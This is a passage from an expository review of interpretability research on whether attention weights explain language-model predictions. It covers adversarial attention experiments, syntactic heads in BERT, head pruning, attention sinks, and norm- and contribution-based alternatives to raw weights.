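When the encoder uses context, almost all the attention weight can move to "was" and the prediction hardly changes. The review still looks negative because of "waste", which is where the encoder got the signal. If the encoder doesn't use context, moving the weight this way brings a confident prediction close to even odds.

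With the original weights, the vector at "waste" contributed most of the output, but the prediction didn't depend on the model weighting that vector heavily.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with replaced weights, partly because of what "explanation" can mean. They argue that if an explanation only has to be plausible, a second one doesn't refute the first, and the way to judge an explanation is to ask people, which Jain and Wallace had not done. They agree that finding several very different sets of weights for one prediction is a problem if an explanation must be faithful, but they say people use attention as *an* explanation, and there may be others.

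They also object that Jain and Wallace treated each weight as a free number. In a trained model, the attention step computes the weights, and this step was trained together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace also ran a new search for every text, so they never showed that one model could compute all those adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had conceded that the attention step might be unlikely to produce such weights.

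In their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) recount Jain's answer. He agreed that researchers should study the whole attention step and that a prediction can have several valid causes. But he asked why papers then show heat maps of a few examples, and whether the weights show which of those causes the model used. This seems a fair criticism of the usual practice, because someone looking at a heat map sees only the weights, not the step that computed them.

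### Four tests of learned weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using the same kind of LSTM classifier on six of the two-class datasets. They first checked whether the models needed attention at all by training versions that give every token the same weight and comparing F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on the news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets, since shuffled weights prove little about attention in a model that does about as well without it. They kept SST as a borderline case.

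In the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much the weights vary by chance by retraining the model eight times with different random seeds. On SST, the weights stayed surprisingly similar. For texts without a diabetes diagnosis, they differed widely between runs. This variation makes it less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for these texts. It also makes the weights harder to interpret, because the heat map for such a text depends partly on the random seed.

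For the third test, they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, and made it use attention weights from other sources. If the LSTM's weights identify informative words, they should help a model that has no access to context. The table gives F1 for the four remaining datasets.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
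| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, weights from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, though the difference on SST is tiny. On diabetes, its F1 was 0.753 with the LSTM's weights and 0.404 with uniform weights. So the LSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task.

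The last row of the table comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first model's predictions with different attention. For each text, training minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term is the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities. The second rewards the new model for moving its attention weights away from the old ones, and λ sets the strength of that reward. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method has to produce one attention step that works for all texts.

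Models trained adversarially to use different attention weights performed about as well as the originals. With weights at an average Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of at least 0.4 from the original, they reached F1 scores of 0.775 on diabetes, 0.942 on anaemia, 0.823 on SST and 0.906 on IMDB. On IMDB, F1 was still 0.905 at a JSD of 0.615, which is near the maximum, but on diabetes it dropped to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646. Jain and Wallace's separate searches had nevertheless made the weights seem freer to change than they are. In one review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", their method put all the weight on a single arbitrary token, while the adversarially trained model still spread it over several.

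The word-by-word network performed badly when it used the weights from three of the four adversaries. Wiegreffe and Pinter see this as evidence that ordinary training teaches the attention step something meaningful that an adversary can't easily reproduce. The exception was the anaemia adversary, whose weights had stayed closer to the originals.

This supports reading attention as a rough indication of which words are informative in general. It is weaker evidence that attention weights are faithful to the model that produced them. An adversary's LSTM may have moved the signal from "waste" into the vector at "was". A large weight on "was" would then correctly show where that model got its information, but the test would penalise it because "was" is useless to a network that reads words separately.

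### Removing the most heavily weighted parts

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, written at about the same time as Jain and Wallace's paper, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention step by importance, not whether they identify important words. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the others so that the weights again summed to 1. They did not change the encoder's output, so the other vectors still contained any information the encoder had already copied into them.

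Serrano and Smith's models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models applied attention to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences, while others applied it once, to all the words. Serrano and Smith always tested the last attention step.

For the models with a recurrent encoder and attention over sentences, Serrano and Smith compared removing the sentence with the largest weight to removing another sentence at random. The table, from their paper, shows the percentage of test texts for which each removal changed the decision.

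| Dataset | Only the top sentence | Only the random sentence | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

The sentence with the largest weight was clearly more important than a random one. Yet removing it changed the decision for only 9% to 14% of texts, even though these models typically average over ten sentences or fewer. Repetition is probably part of the reason. If several sentences in a question are obviously about sport, any one of them is enough to classify it, so deleting one would have no effect even if the weights accurately showed what the model used.

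Serrano and Smith therefore also removed vectors in order of decreasing attention weight until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. They compared this order with a random order and with rankings by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight and by the product of gradient and weight. The attention order usually took fewer removals than the random order but often far more than the gradient order. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision first at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

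The gradients' advantage came from texts where several vectors had to be removed to change the decision. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the single vector with the largest gradient changed the decision less often than removing the one with the largest weight.

The encoder made a large difference here too. With a recurrent encoder and attention over words, the decision often stayed the same until most of the text was removed. With an encoder that mixes in only the nearest neighbours, it changed much sooner. With no encoder, it changed sooner still, and attention weights ranked the vectors about as well as gradients or better. The invented "waste" example suggests this pattern, since an encoder that spreads the signal leaves many vectors able to carry the decision.

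*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) also changes the recurrent model to try to fix the problem. It repeats the removal test on an ordinary LSTM and on the modified one. It reports that the ordinary model's decision again stayed the same until a large share of its vectors was removed, while in the modified model, vectors with higher weights were more important. How well attention explains a classifier therefore depends partly on the classifier's design.

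### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

Both problems also occur in transformers. Different attention weights can give a head the same output, and the layers mix information between positions, as an LSTM does.

The experiments are harder to apply to transformers. In Jain and Wallace's classifiers, everything the output layer receives passes through one weighted average. In a transformer, a head only adds its result to a residual stream that already holds other information, and other heads can compensate for a change in its weights. If replacing one head's weights leaves the prediction unchanged, that is therefore weaker evidence that the original weights were uninformative. Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention and self-attention might behave differently from the models they tested.

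Transformers also have far more attention weights to examine. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a Llama model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer produces about 160,000 sets of weights for a text of 100 tokens. Making a single heat map requires choosing among these sets or combining them, and the choice affects which words the map highlights. Developers can also train a model, including a transformer such as BERT, to have misleading attention weights.

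Both sides had wanted faithful explanations of individual predictions, and both had found adversarial weights, with varying success. By the time of their talk, they agreed that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, depending on the dataset and the model. They also stressed that nobody has a ground truth for faithfulness, so researchers must persuade others that their tests measure something meaningful. Their own plots can support opposite conclusions. When an adversary's predictions quickly drift from the original model's as its weights change, one can conclude that the weights are hard to manipulate. But one can also conclude the opposite, because the drift is small in absolute terms and weights vary a lot between random seeds.

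Jain and Wiegreffe also worked together on a different approach, in which a model uses attention to select part of the text and then classifies only that part. This guarantees that the classification depends only on the selected text, but it doesn't explain why the model selected it.

In 2023, they considered attention "no longer very useful" for explaining individual answers, given the tasks people now set language models, but thought it still mattered for understanding the mechanisms inside transformers. Bastings and Filippova, cited in *Order in the Court* (2021), had earlier asked why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when methods designed to measure importance already exist.

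Some researchers still use attention weights as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which statutes apply to a court case and shows how much attention it gives each sentence. The paper cites the argument that attention can be one explanation among several, and tests it by removing the sentences with the highest weights to see how the predictions change. This is a sensible check, because a reader of the heat map would otherwise assume that the predictions depend on those sentences.

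### Raising attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied the question in models that generate text. They started from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry information across a sentence. If these tokens are useful because of the attention they receive, increasing that attention should help the model.

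To increase it, they added a constant δ to the attention score of every such token before the softmax, in all heads and layers:

αᵢⱼ = softmax(sᵢⱼ + δ) if token j is a function token, and softmax(sᵢⱼ) otherwise

where a single softmax runs over all the scores together. With δ = 2, the largest value they tried, the average weight on function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, or by 16% and 24%. This is a modest rise for such a bias, which multiplies a token's exponential in the softmax by 7.4.

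The models gained little or nothing. GPT-2 and the 1B LLaMA model showed no significant improvement at any distance. On average, OPT-1.3B improved by 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got worse by 0.3 points at 40 to 90 tokens. Its average change over all distances was about zero. The 3B LLaMA model got worse, by up to 5 points.

Adding new function tokens worked better. When Dangal and Shakya inserted commas near clause boundaries, predictions suffered less than when they inserted random words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the probability of the target word fell by 0.007 with commas and by 0.029 with random words. They conclude that function tokens help through the information their vectors hold, and that drawing more attention to an existing vector adds no information to it. However, they inserted the random words at random positions, so some of the benefit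 may come from where the commas were placed.

Their figures don't support another of their arguments, that a model's average attention to distant tokens does not predict how well it retrieves facts. Between 5 and 80 tokens back, average attention fell by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B. In a test where the model had to rank the right name above three others, the models' success rates at 80 tokens were 10%, 58.5% and 84% respectively, so the models that lost less attention did better. GPT-2 has about a tenth as many parameters as the other two, which could explain its poor result but not the gap between LLaMA-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B.

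The experiment with δ is better evidence, but Dangal and Shakya acknowledge its limits. They confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens. Farther back, the first token might have received the extra weight, so the lack of benefit there is hard to interpret. The LLaMA results come from two random seeds, and they call the harm to the 3B model preliminary. All the models had at most 3.2 billion parameters and no instruction training, and their input was English Wikipedia text of up to 512 tokens.

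Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here, because Dangal and Shakya imposed the bias after training, so the models had never learned to use it. They also applied the same bias to every head, which could have helped some heads and disrupted others. They note that averages over all heads can hide the few that specialise in syntax.

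## Heads in BERT that follow grammar

In BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, some heads consistently give their largest weight to a grammatically related word, such as the verb that an object belongs to.

BERT learned from 3.3 billion tokens of English, without grammatical labels, by predicting masked words and judging whether one passage followed another. The base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all. Researchers name heads by layer and number, so head 8-10 is the tenth head of layer 8.

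### Scoring each head as a parser

Linguists can describe a sentence as a set of links in which each word depends on another word, its parent. In "the cat chased a mouse", "the" depends on "cat", while "cat" and "mouse" depend on "chased" as its subject and object. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested how well each head finds such links in Wall Street Journal articles with annotated grammar. For each word, they took the word given the largest weight as the head's prediction, ignoring the special tokens that mark where a text begins and ends. They scored each head in both directions, from a word to its parent and from the parent to the word.

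Many links are easy to guess. For example, the parent of "the" is often the next word. Clark and colleagues therefore compared the heads with a baseline that always picks the word a fixed distance away, using the distance that works best for each relation. The table shows some of their results.

| Link | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner to noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
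| Direct object to verb | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary to verb ("was" to "sold") | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Other auxiliary to verb ("will" to "sell") | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 |
| Possessive to noun | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition to its object | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective to noun | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject to verb | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
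| Particle to verb ("up" to "gave") | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| All relations | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The head for direct objects is right more than twice as often as the baseline. The head for particles scores higher, at 99.1%, but guessing the previous word already gets 91.4%. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head barely beats the baseline. The possessive score depends on a generous rule, because Clark and colleagues counted head 7-6 as correct when it linked the "'s", although the annotators had linked the owner.

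They then tested coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing, as "Maria" and "she" might. When an expression referred to something mentioned earlier, head 5-4 put its largest weight on a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention was right 27% of the time, choosing the nearest one with the same main word 52%, and using a simple rule-based system 69%. Coreference links are usually longer than grammatical ones, so picking a word at a fixed distance would help little.

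No single head parses whole sentences well, but the heads may do so together. To measure this, Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the weights of all 144 heads while leaving BERT unchanged. It computes the probability that word i is the parent of word j as

p(i | j) ∝ exp(Σₖ (wₖ αᵏᵢⱼ + uₖ αᵏⱼᵢ))

where αᵏᵢⱼ is head k's attention weight from word i to word j, and wₖ and uₖ are learned numbers that set how much each head counts in each direction. This classifier found the right parent for 61% of words. A version that also adjusted the numbers to the two words involved reached 77%. A small network that used the words and the distance between them, but no attention, reached 58%, and the 77% version fell to 30% with attention from a mostly untrained BERT. BERT's weights therefore contain a lot of information about grammar. But the classifier learned to extract it from annotated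 sentences, which doesn't show that BERT's own later layers do the same.

### Picking the best of many heads

Each accuracy in the table is the score of the best head for that relation. Clark and colleagues could choose from 288 scores per relation, one for each of 144 heads in each of two directions, and the highest of so many scores tends to overstate how well that head would do on new sentences. Suppose all 144 heads had a true accuracy of 40% on objects and made their errors independently. If researchers tested them on 50 objects, the best head would score about 58% on average. With 5,000 objects, it would score about 42%, so luck matters much less in a large collection such as the Wall Street Journal articles.

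Having many heads also offers many different patterns to match, and more data doesn't remove that advantage. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) repeated the search on a larger BERT with 384 heads and, as a control, on a copy with random, untrained weights. The best untrained heads found only 11% to 22% of the links, depending on the relation. The best trained heads found 86% of the links between objects and verbs and 61% of those between subjects and verbs, while always choosing the word at a fixed distance found about 40% of each. So the match comes from training and not just from searching many heads.

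Simpler rules could still explain some of these results. A head that attended from every noun to the nearest verb would probably beat both the untrained network and the fixed-distance baseline on objects, even if it treated subjects the same way. Htut and colleagues also tried to build complete parse trees from single heads. The trees were not much better than a trivial baseline, even though the method started from the correct root of each sentence.

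### Which heads survive pruning

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested whether a translation model needs its readable heads. They examined the 48 encoder heads of a transformer and found three recognisable functions:

- Positional heads gave their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads beat a fixed-distance baseline by a clear margin on at least one of four grammatical relations. In an English–Russian model trained on film subtitles, the best head for linking objects to verbs was right 84% of the time, against 46% for the baseline.
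- One head in the first layer mostly attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

Voita and colleagues then multiplied each head's output by a gate g between 0 and 1 and continued training the encoder to minimise

translation loss + λ Σₕ (1 − P(gₕ = 0))

The second term is the expected number of heads still in use, so a larger λ removes more of them. With 10 of its 48 heads, the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model on a standard English–Russian dataset, and with 4 heads it stayed within 0.25 BLEU on the subtitles. Pruning removed the heads with recognisable functions last, and a subtitle model with 17 heads left still had all the functions.

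This is good evidence that the functions help translation, but weaker evidence about particular heads. The encoder kept training as it lost heads, so the remaining heads could take over functions from the lost ones. Voita and colleagues saw this when few heads remained, as some positional heads also began to follow grammatical links.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without any further training. Removing any one of the 96 encoder heads in their English–French translator changed the BLEU score significantly in only 8 cases, and in half of those the score rose. They then used gradients to estimate each head's importance and removed the least important ones together. The translator could lose about 20% of its heads, and a BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another could lose about 40%, before performance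 fell noticeably. Beyond that it dropped sharply, so many heads that can be removed individually can't all be removed together.

Some layers depend on having several heads. When Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in the translation model's last cross-attention layer, BLEU fell by 13.6 points. In most other layers, the loss was small.

They also checked whether choosing the best head had inflated these results. When they chose and tested the heads on the same sentences, keeping only one head in an encoder layer lowered BLEU by 0.31 on average over the six layers. When they tested the chosen heads on a different set, the drop was 0.71. The two sets may differ in other ways, but one would expect a larger drop if each chosen head's advantage was partly luck.

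### Readable heads and useful heads

Neither experiment shows that BERT uses head 8-10 to work out which verb an object belongs to, because Clark and colleagues didn't remove any heads and Michel and colleagues didn't examine what the heads they removed attended to. Clark and colleagues say they want to know what the model has learned, and they consider a head that follows a grammatical relation an important finding even if the model doesn't always use it for its predictions. That seems fair, but anyone who highlights the head's weights to explain a prediction is also claiming that the model used the head to make that prediction.

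A head can follow a relation closely and still have little effect on the output. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, found apparent cases of this in EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. One of its heads attends strongly from a German pronoun to the English pronoun it translates. Forcing this weight to values from 0.01 to 0.99 did not significantly change the model's accuracy at choosing the right German pronoun. The researchers suspect that other heads with similar patterns make this one redundant. Forcing a different head to attend to the word that determines the pronoun's gender raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, from 83.1%. How strongly a head usually attended to a word was a poor guide to whether more attention would help.

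Conversely, a head can be useful without making much difference to an overall score. Maka and colleagues point out that errors in the few words that depend on context barely affect measures such as BLEU. A head that helped only with unusual pronouns could therefore look dispensable in a pruning experiment.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested whether BERT needs grammatical attention during training. When they trained BERT normally, heads that follow grammatical links appeared within a short period, and soon afterwards the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They then trained models with a penalty on large attention weights between grammatically linked words, and these models never learned to handle complex grammar.

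This is stronger evidence that the model uses grammatical attention than a match with annotations is. But the penalty would have discouraged any head from connecting grammatically linked words, so the result doesn't show that the model relies on the readable heads in particular. Across models trained from different random seeds, how closely attention followed grammar did not correlate with grammatical ability, and rewarding such attention throughout training made the final model worse.

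### Looking at a head on all kinds of text

Clark and colleagues' scores measure what a head does when a particular relation is present, but not what it does the rest of the time. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining heads on a broad sample of text. The tool shows where a head's weights are large, which tokens it usually connects, and which features contribute to an attention score. A feature here is a direction in the model's vectors that researchers have associated with a recognisable property, such as being about Zambia.

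The Anthropic team applied the tool to the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found that one of the model's heads helps measure the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the head does this by attending from one line break to an earlier one. It also connects the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that the behaviours really are different and don't just look different to a person. A head can combine such roles because its output has many dimensions. It can write information about years in one direction and about line breaks in another, and later layers can separate the two.

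A head's role can also be broader than the task in which it was first found. Researchers had found a head that helps the model answer multiple-choice questions by picking the right option, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head identifies what the model is about to mention, which helps the model repeat something from earlier in the text. They say they don't yet have a description precise enough to test on every example.

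A head with a consistent role can look erratic to someone who sees only the words. In tests of another head with made-up lists of five cities, four from the country named and one foreign, the weight from the country's name to the foreign city was higher than to any other city 98% of the time. But in a real text about a trip to Zambia, the head's weight from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" was 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08.

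Heads with mixed roles seem to be common. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B into twelve types, including attention to the previous token and to earlier occurrences of the same word. He excluded tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. In the median head, the most common type received only 23% of the remaining weight, and only one head came close to having a single role. However, several of the types are ranges of distance, and none is a grammatical relation. A head that always linked objects to their verbs would spread its weight over several types and count as mixed, so the heads are probably more specialised than these results suggest.

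### One function in several heads

Several heads can also share a function in a way that no single heat map shows. Suppose two heads at the position of "she" each give a weight of 0.5 to "Maria" and 0.5 to "letter". Along the direction that matters for the prediction, the first head's values are 1 for both words, while the second head's are 1 for "Maria" and −1 for "letter". Added together, the heads pass on 1 from "Maria" and 0 from "letter", so they select the right word even though both heat maps show an even split.

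In *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary 2025 update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for signs that attention heads work in combination in an 18-layer transformer. They trained a substitute for an attention layer, made of 100,000 features that could each move information with any mixture of the layer's heads. In a second version, each feature had to use a single head. This version usually needed two to four times as many features active at once to reproduce the layer equally well. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often connected words that seemed unrelated.

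This suggests that single heads are often the wrong unit to study, but a simpler description of a layer doesn't prove that the model computes its output that way. A year later, Luger and colleagues still suspected that some functions are spread over several heads, but they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They wanted to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when several are viewed together.

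*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), published five months after HeadVis, adds evidence from a different method. It splits a model's weight matrices into small components and reports that those in attention layers are interpretable and usually span several heads. It examines attention to the previous token, among other behaviours. Luger and colleagues may not have had this example in mind, since single heads can show the behaviour clearly. In BERT, four heads put more than half their attention on the previous token.

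Calling BERT's head 5-4 a "coreference head" is risky. Clark and colleagues scored it only on expressions that had an earlier mention, so the 65% accuracy doesn't describe its behaviour on other words. The head did particularly well with ordinary nouns, which they think may be because it can match synonyms. If so, it might link any two similar nouns, whether or not they refer to the same thing. A text about two different dogs would test this better than another set of correct pairs. Removing the head would not settle the question by itself, because other heads might compensate, and any new errors might come from losing something else the head does.

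## Tokens that receive most of the weight and contribute little

The grammar scores in the previous section left out BERT's special tokens. Yet Clark and colleagues found that in layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention weight goes to one of them, the separator that follows each passage in the input. It occurs twice in a typical 128-token sample, so an even split across tokens would give it about 1/64 of the weight. Heads in the early layers attend heavily to the special token that opens the input, and heads in the last layers attend heavily to full stops and commas.

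Clark and colleagues think a head falls back on the separator when its usual function doesn't apply. In the head that links objects to their verbs, for example, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. They call this use of the separator a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. To test how much attention to the separator matters, they computed the gradient of BERT's training error with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, the gradients for separators are very small, so small changes in the weight on a separator hardly affect what BERT predicts. They doubt that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because heads at the separator's own position put over 90% of their weight on separators and so take in almost nothing from the passage.

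In models that generate text, the first token usually receives most of the weight and contributes little. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens attention sinks. In Llama-2-7B, they found heavy weight on the first token in every layer after the first two. They were trying to save memory. A model that writes a long text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. The table shows how this affected the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 5, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens.

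| Keys and values kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 tokens | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 tokens | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks instead of the first 4 tokens, and last 1,020 tokens | 5.60 |

The model performs badly without its first tokens, but it hardly matters which tokens they are. This is because the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1. If the first token has a weight of 0.7, deleting it multiplies every other weight by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so the head writes more than three times as much of everything else to its output. The collapse therefore shows that something has to hold the weight, not that later tokens need information from the first ones. Its size also varies between models. Removing the first tokens raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from about 10 to 3,360, but Falcon-7B's only from 12 to 18.

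### Multiplying the weight by the length of the vector

A head's output is a sum of vectors, so how much a token adds depends on its vector as well as its weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* starts from this observation. Let ṽⱼ = W_O vⱼ be the value of token j after the output projection, so that the head's output at position i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ṽⱼ

The paper measures each token's contribution by the length, or norm, of its term in this sum, αᵢⱼ‖ṽⱼ‖, and calls this method norm-based analysis.

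On 992 passages from Wikipedia, special tokens and punctuation receive most of the weight in BERT, but they add little when each weight is multiplied by the length of the token's vector. This is because heads that give a separator a large weight tend to give it a short vector. The paper reports a rank correlation between weight and length of −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the opening token, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

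The short vectors also explain the tiny gradients that Clark and colleagues found. The gradient with respect to a weight αᵢⱼ is the dot product of ṽⱼ with the gradient at the head's output, so a short ṽⱼ makes it small. Neither result depends on the other's method, and together they are good evidence that attention to BERT's separator has very little effect.

BERT treats common words in a similar way. Rarer words tend to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but rarity is almost unrelated to attention weight (0.06). If a heat map shows "the" getting as much weight as a rare noun, BERT may be distinguishing the two words through their values instead. For most tokens, however, correcting for vector length makes only a modest difference, since the lengths within a typical head vary by about 22% around their average.

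The paper also applied its method to word alignment, using a German–English translation model. The table gives the alignment error rate in the best layer, averaged over five training runs. The last column gives the rate when each target word is linked to the source word with the longest weighted vector, rather than the one with the largest weight.

| When the attention is read | By weight | By weight and length |
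|---|---|---|
| While the decoder predicts the target word | 47.7% | 41.4% |
| One step later, when that word is the decoder's input | 29.8% | 25.0% |

With both changes, the alignments are better than fast-align's (28.4%) but worse than GIZA++'s (21.0%). Most of the improvement comes from reading the attention one step later, when heads in the early layers attend to the source word that corresponds to the target word the decoder has just taken in. Vector length accounts for about 5 of the 23 points of improvement, mainly by discounting the token that ends the source sentence, which is another sink. Much of the poor alignment that researchers had found in transformers may therefore have come from pairing the weights with the wrong target word.

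### Adding the direction

Length still leaves out whether two vectors point the same way. A long vector can cancel part of the output instead of adding to it. The contribution weights of Cunningham and Muça Cirone take this into account, and they follow from the sum above in two steps. First take the dot product of both sides with the output o itself:

‖o‖² = Σⱼ αⱼ (o · ṽⱼ)

Dividing by ‖o‖² gives terms that add up to 1, one for each token. Since o · ṽⱼ = ‖o‖ ‖ṽⱼ‖ cos θⱼ, where θⱼ is the angle between the two vectors, each term is

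cⱼ = αⱼ × (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos θⱼ

This is the measure applied to "the river bank" earlier: weight times relative length times cosine.

Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.7 and a content word a weight of 0.3. The first token's projected value is (−0.2, 0) and the word's is (2, 1). The output is (0.46, 0.30), with a length of 0.55.

| Token | Weight | Weight × length | Relative length | Cosine | Contribution |
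|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.36 | −0.84 | −0.21 |
| Content word | 0.3 | 0.67 | 4.07 | 0.99 | 1.21 |

The first token looks more than twice as important as the word when only their attention weights are compared. It supplies about a sixth of the total when vector length is also counted. The contribution weights show that it adds nothing to the output and cancels part of the word's contribution.

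The contribution of −0.21 leaves out part of the first token's effect. Deleting the token before the softmax would give the word all the weight and make the output (2, 1), four times as long as the actual output. Setting the token's value vector to zero would give (0.6, 0.3), which is close to the actual output. So in this example the first token matters mostly because it takes up weight. Ferrando and Costa-jussà made a similar argument about uninformative source tokens in translation.

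In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token receives 0.708 of the weight on average and contributes 0.142 of the attention layers' output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's table lists the same figures for the 3B model, so one row may be a copying error. For the 1B model, the figures are 0.632 and 0.243. Taking direction into account raised the first token's share of the output in that model from 0.147, based on weight and length alone, to 0.243, although Cunningham and Muça Cirone say it lowers the share. In all of these results, the first token contributes much less than its weight suggests.

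For the remaining tokens, the weight is a better indicator of how much each token contributes. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone calculated how much of the variation in contributions each factor explains, alone or multiplied by another.

| Factors | First token (%) | Later tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 7.9 | 44.9 |
| Cosine | 51.8 | 2.8 |
| Weight × relative length | 15.7 | 57.9 |
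| Weight × cosine | 61.1 | 83.4 |
| Relative length × cosine | 72.5 | 2.1 |

Weight explains almost none of the variation in the first token's contribution. It explains 45% of the variation for later tokens, and weight and direction together explain 83%. Because a contribution is defined as the product of all three factors, these percentages describe how the factors vary and do not test whether contributions matter to the model's predictions.

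### Removing tokens by rank

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested a way of ranking tokens in four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each head, they scored a token by its average contribution to all later positions, ignoring the sign. They then set the values of the highest-ranked tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured the rise in perplexity. In a second run, they did the same with the lowest-ranked tokens. If the ranking is good, perplexity should rise a lot in the first run and little in the second.

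On school maths problems, contribution weights did best on both measures for every model and at every removal rate, and raw attention weights did worst. Adding vector length helped, and adding direction helped more. Results on educational web pages were similar. LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy on test questions longest when the tokens removed were those ranked lowest by contribution.

The main tests protected the sinks from removal. Without that protection, removing the tokens with the largest attention weights made the models collapse immediately. Contribution weights ranked the sinks lower, so removing tokens in that order did damage more gradually. The test rates a ranking as better when removing its top tokens does more damage, so the raw weights scored higher. Cunningham and Muça Cirone count this as a failure of the raw weights, arguing that sinks have no meaning of their own. Both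 readings make sense, but they use "important" differently. The model needs the sinks to work, but someone who wants to know which words an answer came from should ignore them.

A model may still need a token that contributes little. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the measures ranked some of them near the bottom. When the researchers removed the lowest-ranked tokens without protecting the sinks, the model deteriorated early.

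### Why the weight has to go somewhere

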